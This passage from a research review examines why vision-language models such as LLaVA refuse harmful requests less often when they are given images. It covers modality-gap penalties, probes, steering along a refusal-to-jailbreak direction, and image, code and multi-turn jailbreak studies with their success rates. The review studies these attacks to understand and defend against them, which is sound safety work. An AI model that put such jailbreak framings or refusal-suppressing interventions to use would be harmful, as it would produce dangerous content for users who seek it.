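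Huang and colleagues designed MoCa, another method of reducing MIR, to improve visual ability. It multiplies the image vectors at each layer by learned weights and adds a learned shift. In their tests on LLaVA, it lowered MIR from 3.37 to 3.16, a much smaller change than ReGap's. When Yang and colleagues tested MoCa for safety, it reduced harmful answers on web photographs by 17.5 points, slightly more than ReGap, but by only 2.4 points on average. If the size of the gap determined how often a model refuses, ReGap should have done much better than MoCa on the photographs too.

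### Where and when to apply the penalty

Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty in other places. The table gives the resulting unsafe-response rates for LLaVA on two versions of HADES.

| Where they applied the penalty | Web photographs | Original images |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Input to the backbone, during pretraining | 52.0 | 63.2 |
| First three layers | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Last layer | 63.5 | 69.7 |
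| During fine-tuning instead of pretraining | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Penalising the gap in deeper layers helped a little with the photographs but made the model slightly less safe with the original images. This may not count against the idea that separation in deeper layers weakens refusal, because only the projector could change, and it may have had too little influence on the vectors several layers later. The ablation results don't include how far each version narrowed the gap, so we can't tell whether the penalty failed to narrow it or narrowed it without making the model safer.

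Applying the penalty during fine-tuning sometimes made the model produce no useful answers. Using only some of LLaVA's 576 image vectors in the penalty was less effective than using all of them and saved almost no training time. The full penalty lengthened training by about 5 percent.

### What else did the penalty change?

The ReGap experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the gap themselves and then measured safety. The two models they compared share the same backbone and captions, so neither can explain the difference in safety. But the experiment shows the effect of the penalty used to change the gap, which is not quite the same as the effect of the gap itself.

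The average squared distance between image and text vectors can be split into three parts:

L_sim = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + spread of the image vectors + spread of the text vectors

where spread means the average squared distance of the vectors from their own mean. The text vectors are fixed during pretraining, so the projector can lower the penalty by moving the centre of the image vectors towards the text, or by making the image vectors more alike. In the one-dimensional example, the penalty starts at 9² + 4² + 1² = 98. It reaches its minimum of 1 when every image value equals the text mean, which would erase everything the image contains. The Fréchet distance is lowest when the two spreads are equal. Yang and colleagues say the penalty enforces "fine-grained matching between modalities", but it pulls every patch towards the same average of the text vectors, whatever the patch shows. Only the caption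 loss rewards the projector for keeping a knife distinct from a kitten.

Some loss of visual detail may have contributed to the safety gains. A model that extracts less from a harmful picture might be less influenced by it, which could lower the unsafe-response rate without restoring the refusal learned from text. On ten tests of general ability, the retrained LLaVA scored lower on eight and higher on two. The largest drop was in reading text within images, from 58.2 to 55.6, and the largest gain was on MMStar, a test of questions that require looking at the image, from 32.6 to 35.2. The ten scores average 47.1 without the penalty and 46.5 with it, although the paper reports averages of 49.6 and 48.5. The drop is small by either calculation.

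The penalty also makes the image vectors much shorter, which changes how the backbone processes them. Each layer adds an update to a vector, and Li, Xue and colleagues show that the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. For an update of length C at right angles to a vector h, the angle θ is given by

tan θ = C / ‖h‖

An update of length 1 would turn a typical LLaVA word vector by about 43 degrees but a typical image vector by only 1.4 degrees. Image vectors are so long that they pass through the early layers almost unchanged. Shortening them gives those layers more influence, which might affect refusal even if the image vectors stayed in a different region from the text.

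Shortening the vectors has affected models' abilities differently depending on when researchers did it. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that scaling the projected vectors to a hundredth of their length made the backbone process them more like text but worsened the model's understanding of images. Li, Xue and colleagues instead trained LLaVA-1.5 with an added layer that matched the lengths of image and text vectors, and the model improved on both visual and text-only tests. Neither result concerns safety. To find out how much of ReGap's benefit comes from length, researchers could train a model with matched lengths but no penalty on distance and measure its refusals.

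ReGap might also make a model more robust in general. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, found that in models like CLIP, moving one set of vectors towards the mean of the other made outputs less likely to change when the vectors were slightly altered. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed the same. If this holds for the vectors inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, it could explain part of the improvement on adversarial images, including MiniGPT-4's drop from 59.5 to 14.8 percent. It would explain less of the improvement on ordinary photographs, because nobody had altered them to mislead a model.

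The safety results don't show whether ReGap also made LLaVA refuse more when there was no image, because the text-only rates are for Vicuna. The general tests also contain no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. ReGap could have made LLaVA more cautious overall, as a blank image did with some models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. That would lower LLaVA's unsafe-response rate even if it became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

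A model can also become safer without a penalty on the gap. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small set of harmless requests answered with plain refusals made models significantly safer. This suggests that a lack of refusals in visual training contributes to the problem. But that lack can't explain ReGap's effect, because Yang and colleagues added no refusals.

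More recent work tests the mismatch by changing representations inside a trained model, without retraining it. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that harmful answers are more common when images shift the representations further, and that counteracting the shift restores refusals. (Its repair method shares the name ReGap with the pretraining penalty, but the two are unrelated.) The direction of the shift may matter more than its size, since *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) links harmful answers to one component of the shift.

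## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

In 2024, Liu, Shang and colleagues found that requests with images occupy a separate region of the backbone's representation space from requests without them. Researchers have since proposed two explanations of how this weakens refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that an image makes the model represent a harmful request as a safe one. Wei, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. The second explanation has somewhat better support when the text states the harm. When only the image reveals it, models often detect the harmful content but don't classify it as unsafe, which fits neither explanation exactly.

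Liu, Shang and colleagues recorded the vector at the last input position in the backbone's final layer for each harmful request, with and without an image. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Requests with images, even blank ones, fell in a different area of the plot from text-only requests. But all the requests were harmful, so the plot can't show whether an image brings harmful and harmless requests closer together.

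### Does an image make harm look safe?

Zou and colleagues compared 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. In the harmful set, the text is innocuous and only the image shows what the request is about. Each harmful request came in three versions, with an image containing a generated picture, the request's key words in writing, or both. The researchers made matching versions of the harmless requests, for a total of 480 inputs in each set. They also made a text version of every input by replacing the image with a caption.

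They then trained linear probes on the models' representations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a representation contains a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

where x is the representation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the input as safe, and otherwise as unsafe. High accuracy on new examples means that a flat boundary separates most safe inputs from unsafe ones, though the model itself may not use that boundary.

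Zou and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 on 128 requests of each kind and tested it on the other 32. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90 percent accurate on text but only about 65 percent accurate with images (guessing would give 50 percent). The difference is too large to be chance, even in such a small test. But the 65 percent is a lower limit on how much information the representations contain, because each one has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA and 256 training requests are too few to find the best weights for all of them.

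When a probe trained on text was tested on inputs with images, it classified about 95 percent of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70 percent of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image shifts a request towards the safe side of the boundary.

A uniform shift can't fully explain the lost accuracy. If an image moved every request by the same amount, harmful and harmless requests would stay as far apart as before, and a new probe trained with images would be about 90 percent accurate again. The measures that Zhang and colleagues used for refusals can distinguish a shift from greater overlap between the two groups. The text-trained probe classified 30 percent of the unsafe inputs with images as unsafe, and 5 percent of the safe ones, which gives a separation (d′) of 1.12. On text, 90 percent accuracy corresponds to a separation of about 2.56, if the errors divide evenly.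 Choosing the best boundary for inputs with images would raise the probe's accuracy only from about 62 to 71 percent, assuming the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. So a general shift towards "safe" explains roughly a third of the lost accuracy, and the rest comes from harmful and harmless inputs overlapping more. *VLM-Guard* (2025) also describes such an overlap and attributes it to the modality gap.

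To connect the shift with behaviour, Zou and colleagues defined a safe direction from the average representation of unsafe text inputs to the average of safe ones. They compared this direction with the average change in representation when an image replaced the caption. The cosine between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was above 0.7 for harmful requests the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved requests in the safe direction.

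But this direction may not measure perceived safety alone. A model answers most safe requests and refuses most unsafe ones, so the two averages also differ in whether the model is about to answer or refuse. LLaVA refused about 78 percent of text-only questions, on average, from the eight categories of harm in this experiment. A shift in the safe direction could mean that the model represents the request as harmless, or only that it is about to answer. Either would produce the higher cosine for answered requests.

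Zou and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was harmful. The models were less accurate when the request came with an image than when it was text alone. This is better evidence for distorted perception, because the question is about harm and doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse.

### Do the captions state the harm more plainly?

The comparison between 90 and 65 percent depends on the captions. The tested model wrote them itself, given the request and an instruction to describe the image "based on the request". If the request asks about "this activity", the caption will tend to name the activity. A picture of a person at a laptop could show a crime or office work, but a caption that mentions hacking removes the ambiguity. This makes the probe's task easier on text, so some of the 25-point difference may come from the captions being more explicit than the images.

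The captions are also evidence that the model can recognize what is in the picture. If LLaVA's caption names a weapon, the image vectors gave the backbone enough information to write the word. In that case, the model fails to connect the weapon to a judgement of harm when it answers the original request.

Unclear pictures can't explain all the failures. In the illegal activity category, LLaVA failed to refuse 25.1 percent of requests with generated pictures and 70.3 percent of requests with the key words written in the image. The model refused less often with the written words, even though they make the harm plainer. Zou and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so some of these answers may have been useless or irrelevant.

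In the caption test by Liu, Shang and colleagues, the requests stated the harm in the text and came with harmless pictures, so replacing a picture with a caption did not put any hidden harm into words. LLaVA still gave far more harmful answers with the picture than with the caption. So when the text states the harm, the form of the input matters even if its content is nearly the same.

Researchers could test the captions in Zou's experiment in a similar way. They could have another model write captions without seeing the requests, and ask people to rate how plainly each image and each caption shows the harm. If the probes still did much worse on images rated as showing the harm as plainly as their captions, the wording couldn't be the reason. Zou and colleagues report probe accuracy only for the three kinds of image together. Separate results for images of written words would also help, because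 those images can contain exactly the same words as the text.

### Recognition without refusal

Wei and colleagues object to the data behind the first explanation. The harm in those requests is implicit, meaning that only the image reveals it. Researchers make such requests by rewriting a harmful sentence so that it no longer names the harm, and the new wording might itself make the model more willing to answer. Abstract harms such as fraud are also hard to show in a picture. Wei and colleagues therefore studied explicit harm, which the text states.

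Researchers took 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. They divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those that got a harmful answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat, the refused, answered and harmless inputs formed separate groups. In a PCA of a middle layer of LLaVA, the first component separated harmful from harmless inputs, and the second separated refused from answered ones. Linear probes separated all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.

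Wei and colleagues reason that if an image made the model miss the harm, the model's representations of the harmful requests it answered should resemble those of harmless ones. They found instead that these requests occupy a region of their own in the model's representation space. They call this recognising but failing to refuse.

They also found safety warnings in a substantial share of the harmful answers, including answers to requests with implicit harm. A model that writes "this is illegal" has evidently connected the subject with harm. However, the search probably counted too many warnings, because its list of phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical" but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which can introduce any kind of advice. In the full answer that the paper prints as an example, "it is essential to" appears once in a real warning and once in advice on avoiding detection.

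The real warning in that example comes at the end, after several steps of harmful advice. By then the model's input includes its own answer as well as the request, so it may have recognised the harm only after writing the advice. A warning in the first sentence would be much stronger evidence that the model recognised the harm before it answered.

### The shift and its correction

To measure what an image does to a request, Wei and colleagues compare the representation of the request with and without the image, at the last input position of a given layer. The difference is the image-induced shift:

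Δh = h(image, text) − h(text)

Some of this shift is ordinary visual content that has nothing to do with refusal. To isolate the relevant part, they take 50 requests that the model refused and 50 that it answered harmfully, all with images, and average each group. The unit vector from the first average to the second is the refusal-to-jailbreak direction:

d = (μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal) / ‖μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal‖

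The projection of the shift on this direction is

p = Δh · d

and tells how far the image moves the request from refusal towards a harmful answer. The correction subtracts that part and leaves the rest of the shift in place:

h_corrected = h(image, text) − p d

Wei and colleagues apply it only when p / ‖Δh‖ is greater than 0.2. This ratio is usually below 0.1 for ordinary harmless requests, so most of them stay unchanged.

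Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The refused requests average (2, 0) and the harmful answers average (2, 4), so the direction d is (0, 1), straight up. A request without its image lies at (2, 0.5), close to the refusals. With the image it lies at (5, 3.5), so the shift is (3, 3), with a length of about 4.24. The projection of the shift onto d is 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, and its share of the shift is 3 / 4.24, or 0.71. This is above 0.2, so the correction subtracts (0, 3) and moves the point to (5, 0.5). The request returns to the height it had without the image, close to the refusals, but keeps the horizontal change the image caused.

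For every input, the correction restores the position along d that the request has without its image.

Zou and colleagues apply a correction of the same form, but they use their safe direction and compare the image with its caption. This gives an input with an image the same position along the safe direction as its captioned version. After the correction, harmful and harmless inputs separated again, and the models judged harm about as accurately as they did on text. Some of that improvement follows from the method itself, since the caption supplies information that the model hadn't used when it processed the image.

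Wei and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by changing the representations while keeping the request, the image and the model's weights the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B when they removed different amounts of the projection. Each image combined a generated picture with written key words.

| Part of the projection removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
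|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Four-fifths | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| All | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, on harmful requests that LLaVA had refused. Pushing the representations along the refusal-to-jailbreak direction produced harmful answers to between 67.7 and 80.1 percent of these requests, depending on the strength of the push. An equal push along a random direction changed at most 1.6 percent of the refusals.

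The direction has a large causal effect on whether LLaVA refuses. But a random direction is a fairly weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions it will be nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses. A stronger control would be a direction that separates the same requests by something other than refusal, such as their subject.

### What can groups sorted by outcome show?

The separation between the representations of refused and answered requests isn't evidence that the model recognized the harm. These representations come from the last input position, just before the model writes its first word. Refusals usually begin with phrases like "I'm sorry" and harmful answers don't, so the two groups should be separable in any model, even one that didn't recognize the harm in the requests it answered.

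The harmful requests that the model answered do differ from the harmless ones, as they should if it recognizes harm, but they also differ in other ways. The harmless inputs are everyday questions about photographs, while many of the harmful ones ask for instructions and come with generated pictures or written key words. A probe could therefore tell them apart by subject, phrasing or image style. Zou and colleagues also used two separate sources, but they at least gave both sets the same three image formats.

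The PCA plot doesn't settle this either, because PCA's axes are always at right angles. Finding harm on one axis and refusal on the other therefore doesn't prove that the model represents them separately.

Sorting by outcome could also produce a direction that reflects the subject of the requests, if the model refuses some subjects more than others. Wei and colleagues checked this by estimating the direction from one category of HADES at a time, such as violence or financial harm, and testing the correction on the other four. The average rates of harmful answers were within 1.8 percentage points of those with the general direction, so the direction depends little on any one subject.

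The interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show whether an input moves along it because the model no longer treats the request as harmful or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) gives examples of an intervention that seems to remove the recognition. Before the intervention, a model warned about a hazard that only the image revealed. Afterwards, its answers were still fluent and on topic but showed no sign that it recognised the hazard. Researchers could test which of these happens along the refusal-to-jailbreak direction by pushing a refused request along it and then asking the model whether the request is harmful.

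Measuring harm and refusal at different places would be better still. Zhang and colleagues cite work on text models in which a signal of harmfulness appeared at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal appeared at the end of the whole input. In their own tests, a blank image placed after the request often changed refusal, although it can't change a harmfulness signal at the request's own words. In three of the five models they examined internally, the refusal signal had already shifted before the model wrote its first word.

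In one model, a blank image changed the internal representation of requests. Adding this change to 100 text-only requests led to 21 more refusals, and removing it from requests with images led to 17 fewer. A random change of the same size had neither effect. This supports the part of the second explanation that concerns the final decision, but because a blank image contains no harm, the experiment doesn't test whether the model misses harm in images.

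### Seeing a hazard and judging it unsafe

To recognise harm in a picture, a model must identify what the picture shows and judge that content to be unsafe. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) tested these abilities separately in eight vision-language models, using 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as cyberbullying and self-harm.

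The models first had to choose the right concept for each image from four options. Five of the eight models were correct 90 to 97 percent of the time, including LLaVA-7B at 93 percent. The models then had to say whether the image was safe, for example to view on social media. LLaVA judged only 37.3 percent of the images unsafe. The figure was 94.5 percent when the question named the concept in words. Across the eight models, the range was 14 to 70 percent with images and 81 to 95 percent with words.

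The questions that named a concept also came with a blank image, so the mere presence of an image can't explain LLaVA's 57-point difference. But naming a concept such as "sexual harassment" states the harm more plainly than a photograph usually can, and the captions have the same problem.

The perception scores may also overstate what models notice by themselves. The three wrong options came from other categories of harm, so a model could pick the right one by ruling out the others. Qu and colleagues examined the mistaken safety judgements and found that models sometimes ignored the offensive part of an image and focused on ordinary objects. LLaVA, for example, overlooked an insult written in a picture and focused on the person and the laptop.

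A third of all answers to the perception questions contained no usable choice, often because the model refused. Qu and colleagues excluded these answers, but in the safety questions they counted a refusal as a correct judgement of "unsafe". The two scores therefore don't cover quite the same images, and LLaVA's 93 percent applies only to images for which it gave a usable choice.

Adding a harmful purpose to the question almost removed the difference between images and words. LLaVA then classified 95 percent of the concepts as unsafe when they were shown as images and 100 percent when they were given as text. But it also classified about 74 percent of the images as unsafe when the question gave an acceptable purpose, such as use in a historical documentary. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from alarming words in the question, so it may not show that the model already had the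 information it needed to judge the images and only failed to use it.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made 60 pairs of more closely matched images. The two images in each pair differ only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light. The same request accompanies both images, and is safe with one and unsafe with the other. For example, "Can I cross now?" and a picture of a red light are each harmless alone. The models had to classify the combination as safe or unsafe, and answer a separate question about the changed region, such as whether the light was red.

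Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged unsafe images to be safe 78 times in total. In 61 of those cases (78 percent), the model had correctly answered the question about the changed region. The models therefore usually recognized the detail that made the image unsafe, such as a red light at a crossing, but still judged the situation to be safe.

To trace where the information went, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied representations from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version, one layer and set of positions at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the verdict. The changed part of the image determined the verdict in early layers, the text after the image did in middle layers, and the last input position did in later layers. When a model detected a hazard but missed the danger, too little information had passed from the image to the text after it. Strengthening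 that connection corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards.

They also found that one direction at the last position controlled the verdict for both images and text. A direction estimated from pairs of images changed verdicts on pairs that differed only in a word, and vice versa. These models therefore seem to have a single representation of "unsafe" that evidence from images can reach. The failure occurs earlier, when that evidence doesn't reach it.

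This resembles the first explanation because the model misjudges safety, but it does so despite having detected the hazard. The model was also asked only to judge safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that judged correctly would then refuse.

### Does it matter where the harm is stated?

Each explanation might be right about a different kind of request. Zou and colleagues studied implicit harm, while Wei and colleagues concentrated on explicit harm. An image could keep the model from recognizing implicit harm, and could interfere with refusal when the harm is explicit.

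The results of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues partly fit this idea. They also tested a second set of 57 pairs, in which the image stayed the same and one word of the request made the difference. The three models judged 75, 68 and 49 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 47, 25 and 38 percent of the pairs in which the image made the difference. In the second set, replacing the image with a caption didn't improve the verdicts. The models had more trouble when the decisive evidence was visual, although the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

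Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models given harmful images with neutral requests. The models refused 10 to 93 percent of requests with natural images of harmful content, but 61 to 100 percent of requests with images containing harmful text. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on how much of the harm the model can read in the image.

Other evidence is less clear. Wei and colleagues also tested implicit harm, and the direction they had found with explicit harm still separated refused from answered requests, scoring above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they used pictures with the harmful key words written on them to make sure the models understood. This makes the harm much easier to recognise than in a picture alone, and may have made implicit harm behave more like explicit harm.

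Their tests also let us compare explicit and implicit requests paired with the same kind of image. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models gave more harmful answers to explicit requests in five of six comparisons. On HADES, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 84.9 percent of explicit requests and 67.0 percent of implicit ones. If these models answered mainly because they had missed the harm, stating it in the text should have reduced the harmful answers. The lower rate for implicit requests could partly come from vague answers, which a judge would not mark as harmful.

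The correction gives mixed results too. In LLaVA, it removed 85 percent of the harmful answers to explicit requests from HADES but only 47 percent of those to implicit ones, as one would expect if the model also missed the harm in implicit requests. InternVL-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 81 percent removed for explicit requests and 95 percent for implicit ones.

An image can weaken a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when the text states the harm explicitly, as it did in all the harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues used. When they added a blank image, refusals separated harmful from harmless requests less well in eight of 22 model settings and better in three, with no clear change in the other 11. In most settings, the image affected how readily the model refused more than it affected this separation.

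The studies behind the two explanations also differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

| | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm is, in the main analysis | In the image | In the text |
| Text version | Request with a caption | Request alone |
| Harmful inputs | 480 | 7,290 |
| Harmless inputs | 480, in the same image formats | 3,000 |
| Direction used | Unsafe to safe text | Refusal to harmful answer |
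| Probe results with images | About 65 percent accuracy | Near-perfect scores |

The difference in probe results could come from where the harm is, the larger training set, or the less closely matched harmless inputs. To separate these causes, researchers could write each harmful request in an explicit and an implicit form, and pair both with a harmless request on the same subject and in the same image format. They could then train one probe for harm on text and apply it to every version before checking whether the model refused. If the distinction is right, the probe would still detect harm in the explicit requests that the model answered, but much less often in the implicit ones.

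## What do attacks through pictures, code and several turns show?

Attacks that use pictures, programming contexts or long conversations have drawn harmful answers from vision-language models at high rates, sometimes above 90 percent. These results show that refusal is unreliable in these settings, but they are much weaker evidence that the mismatch between image and text representations is the cause, because code and long conversations also weaken refusal in text-only models. To find out how much the image contributes, researchers have to compare an attack with a text version of it.

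### Abilities that outrun safety training

*Jailbroken* coined the term "mismatched generalisation" for the idea that a model's abilities cover more kinds of input than its safety training does. A model learns to read, translate and program from a huge amount of text, but developers teach it to refuse with far fewer and less varied examples.

When researchers put 32 harmful requests into an unusual encoding, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely make sense of them and gave one harmful answer. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and gave 11, apparently because its safety training didn't cover this ability. The researchers could confirm this explanation only indirectly because they couldn't see OpenAI's training data.

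*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images, because the coverage of safety training depends on the type of input. Code might be similar, if few of the refusals in a model's training occur during programming tasks. Long conversations might be too, since safety data such as BeaverTails consists largely of single questions and answers.

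The image-text mismatch would be one instance of this broader problem, with the position of the image vectors making a request unfamiliar. But a harmful request framed as code reaches the backbone as ordinary word vectors, so narrowing the modality gap would not help the model refuse it.

*Jailbroken* describes another cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and some requests make it more likely to help. A programming task or a friendly conversation could have this effect even if safety training had covered both. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible.

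### What the attacks found

Li, Guo and colleagues used harmful images and reached unsafe-response rates of 90.3 percent with LLaVA-1.5, 71.6 percent with Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1 percent with GPT-4V. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCo*, combined images with a programming context and raised GPT-4o's rate from 7.7 to 52.7 percent. Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, measured rates of up to 91.5 percent for open models and 82.3 percent for closed ones in conversations of several turns that included images. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

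Each attack changes several things at once. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that HADES, the attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, changes both the image and the wording of the request, so its success rate doesn't show how much each change contributes. When Li, Guo and colleagues changed only the wording, the success rate fell from 65.6 to 58.1 percent on LLaVA-1.5 but rose from 34.4 to 51.3 percent on Gemini Pro Vision. They suspect that LLaVA-1.5 often misread the words in the image and took the request for a harmless one, which would mean that a model can appear safer because it misunderstands the request.

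The attack is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of images than the same team's simpler comparison. In that comparison, the requests stayed the same, and even a blank image made most models refuse less.

### The same failures without a picture

Text-only language models also refuse less when a request involves code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports on thirteen models specialised in programming. They refused nearly all requests for information on harmful topics, but complied much more often with matched requests for working code. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Asking for a harmful program isn't quite the same as placing another harmful request in a programming context, as PiCo does, but the result shows that refusals can depend heavily on code even without an image.

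Spreading an attack over several turns has a similar effect. Das and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer conversations made attacks on text-only models more successful. They attribute their own results to the model becoming more inclined to cooperate and losing track of the user's overall intent as a conversation goes on, which could also happen without an image.

### A test with four cells

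A better test presents the harmful content both as text and in an image, and pairs each with both a plain request and one framed as code. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 25% |
| Code framing | 30% | 60% |

With a plain request, the image adds 15 points. With text, the code framing adds 20. If the two effects simply added up, the rate for the code image would be 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 percent. It is 60 percent, so there is an excess of 15 points:

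excess = code image − code text − plain image + plain text = 60 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 15

Comparing all four cells splits the 50-point rise into 20 points from code alone, 15 from the image alone, and 15 that appear only when the two are combined. Readers of a study with only the first and last cells might attribute the whole rise to the image.

That excess is hard to interpret because an image might do more damage in a programming context, or any two unfamiliar features might reinforce each other. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second idea for language models, proposing that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed together. Researchers could check this by combining code with another unusual framing in text alone. If the excess were just as large, the original result would be weak evidence for an effect specific to images.

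The size of the excess also depends on how one expects the effects to combine. In the invented example, the image triples the odds of a harmful answer, from 1:9 to 1:3, and code multiplies them by about 3.9. Together they would give odds of 9:7, or 56 percent, so the example's 60 percent is an excess of less than 4 points. If the effects multiplied the rates instead, the expected rate would be 10 × 2.5 × 3 = 75 percent, and 60 percent would be a shortfall. Researchers should therefore decide how they expect effects to combine before they see the results.

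They also need enough requests. With 750 different requests in each cell, the 95 percent margin of error on the 15-point excess would be about 6 points. With 100, it would be about 17 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Using the same requests in all four cells would usually narrow the margin.

The comparison is fair only if the image and text versions present the same content equally plainly, so if the image disguises the harmful words, the text must disguise them too. It would also help to test the text versions with and without a blank image, since a blank image alone can change how often a model refuses.

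Even a clean difference between text and image wouldn't prove that mismatched representations caused it. To check the cause, researchers could repeat the test while correcting the image-induced shift, as Wei, Li and colleagues did inside LLaVA. If the shift is responsible, the image rates should fall towards the text rates, from 25 towards 10 and from 60 towards 30, while the text rates stay the same.

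### What the code study measured

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in all four conditions, using the 750 requests from HADES. They added a fifth condition with the code framing and disguised text but no image.

| | Text | Disguised text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.7% | – | 12.8% |
| Code framing | 22.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

The excess across the four main cells is 24.9 points, or about 19 if the effects multiply the odds. Most of it seems to come from disguising the words, which also works in text, rather than from images and code reinforcing each other. The image added only 4.9 points over the disguised text, or 37 answers out of 750, which is about what it added to a plain request (5.1 points). In the self-harm category, the disguised text got more harmful answers than the image, 61.3 against 58.7 percent.

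This conclusion is tentative, because nobody measured disguised text with a plain request. The plain-image and code cells may also have used different images, because the plain-image figures are identical in every category to those that Liu, Tang and colleagues report for HADES.

The gap between image and text attacks was larger in newer models. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) compares an attack that uses images with a text-only variant on three Qwen3-VL models. The image version got harmful answers to 48 to 58 percent of requests, and the text variant to 12 to 20 percent. The differences were 28, 41 and 37 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for GPT-4o. If the text variant is otherwise a close match, the image matters a great deal in these models. Because the framing stays the same throughout, the comparison can show the effect of the image but not whether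 the image and the framing reinforce each other.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests, keeping each instruction identical across conditions. Most of the models rarely gave a harmful answer to the request alone or with an unrelated harmless picture, but did so substantially more often with attack images. So the content of an image can affect whether a model gives a harmful answer, even when the instruction stays the same.

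It was much harder to identify which property of the image was responsible. Five tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but only one of these effects could be attributed to a single measured property. That effect was in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the rate fell by about 12 points when the images no longer related to the particular request. In the other models, this effect was undetectable or hard to interpret. In Gemma-3-4B, a minor rendering difference unrelated to the request coincided with a 19-point gap. This gap is less certain because it comes from a single answer to each request, but it is larger than the 12-point effect in Qwen3-VL-8B.

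### The missing text conversation

Das and colleagues tested conversations with images but not the same conversations in text, so their results don't show how much the images contributed. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 77.3 percent of the time at the end of the conversation, compared with 12.3 percent for a single-turn attack on the same benchmark. Both attacks used images, so the presence of an image can't explain the 65-point difference. The conversation might explain it, though the wording of the requests also differed.

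A matched text control would keep every turn and replace each image with text with the same content, including any words in the image. Testing the same requests in a single turn, once with images and once as text, would complete the comparison of images and text across single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

If the model answers the first turn differently with and without images, its reply gives every later turn a different history, which makes the two conversations harder to compare. Letting both run freely would measure the total effect of using images. Researchers could then repeat the test with the same earlier replies inserted in both versions to see how the image affects the final answer.

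### Judges, datasets and attempts

The three attack studies are also hard to compare. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. They scored one attack on three text models with two judges. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successful (96.0 percent), while a language model that assessed the content of the answers counted only 4 (2.7 percent). They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Images could cause a similar problem if a model describes a picture instead of answering the question about it.

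A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. If a judge catches a share T of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of harmless ones, the measured rate is

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

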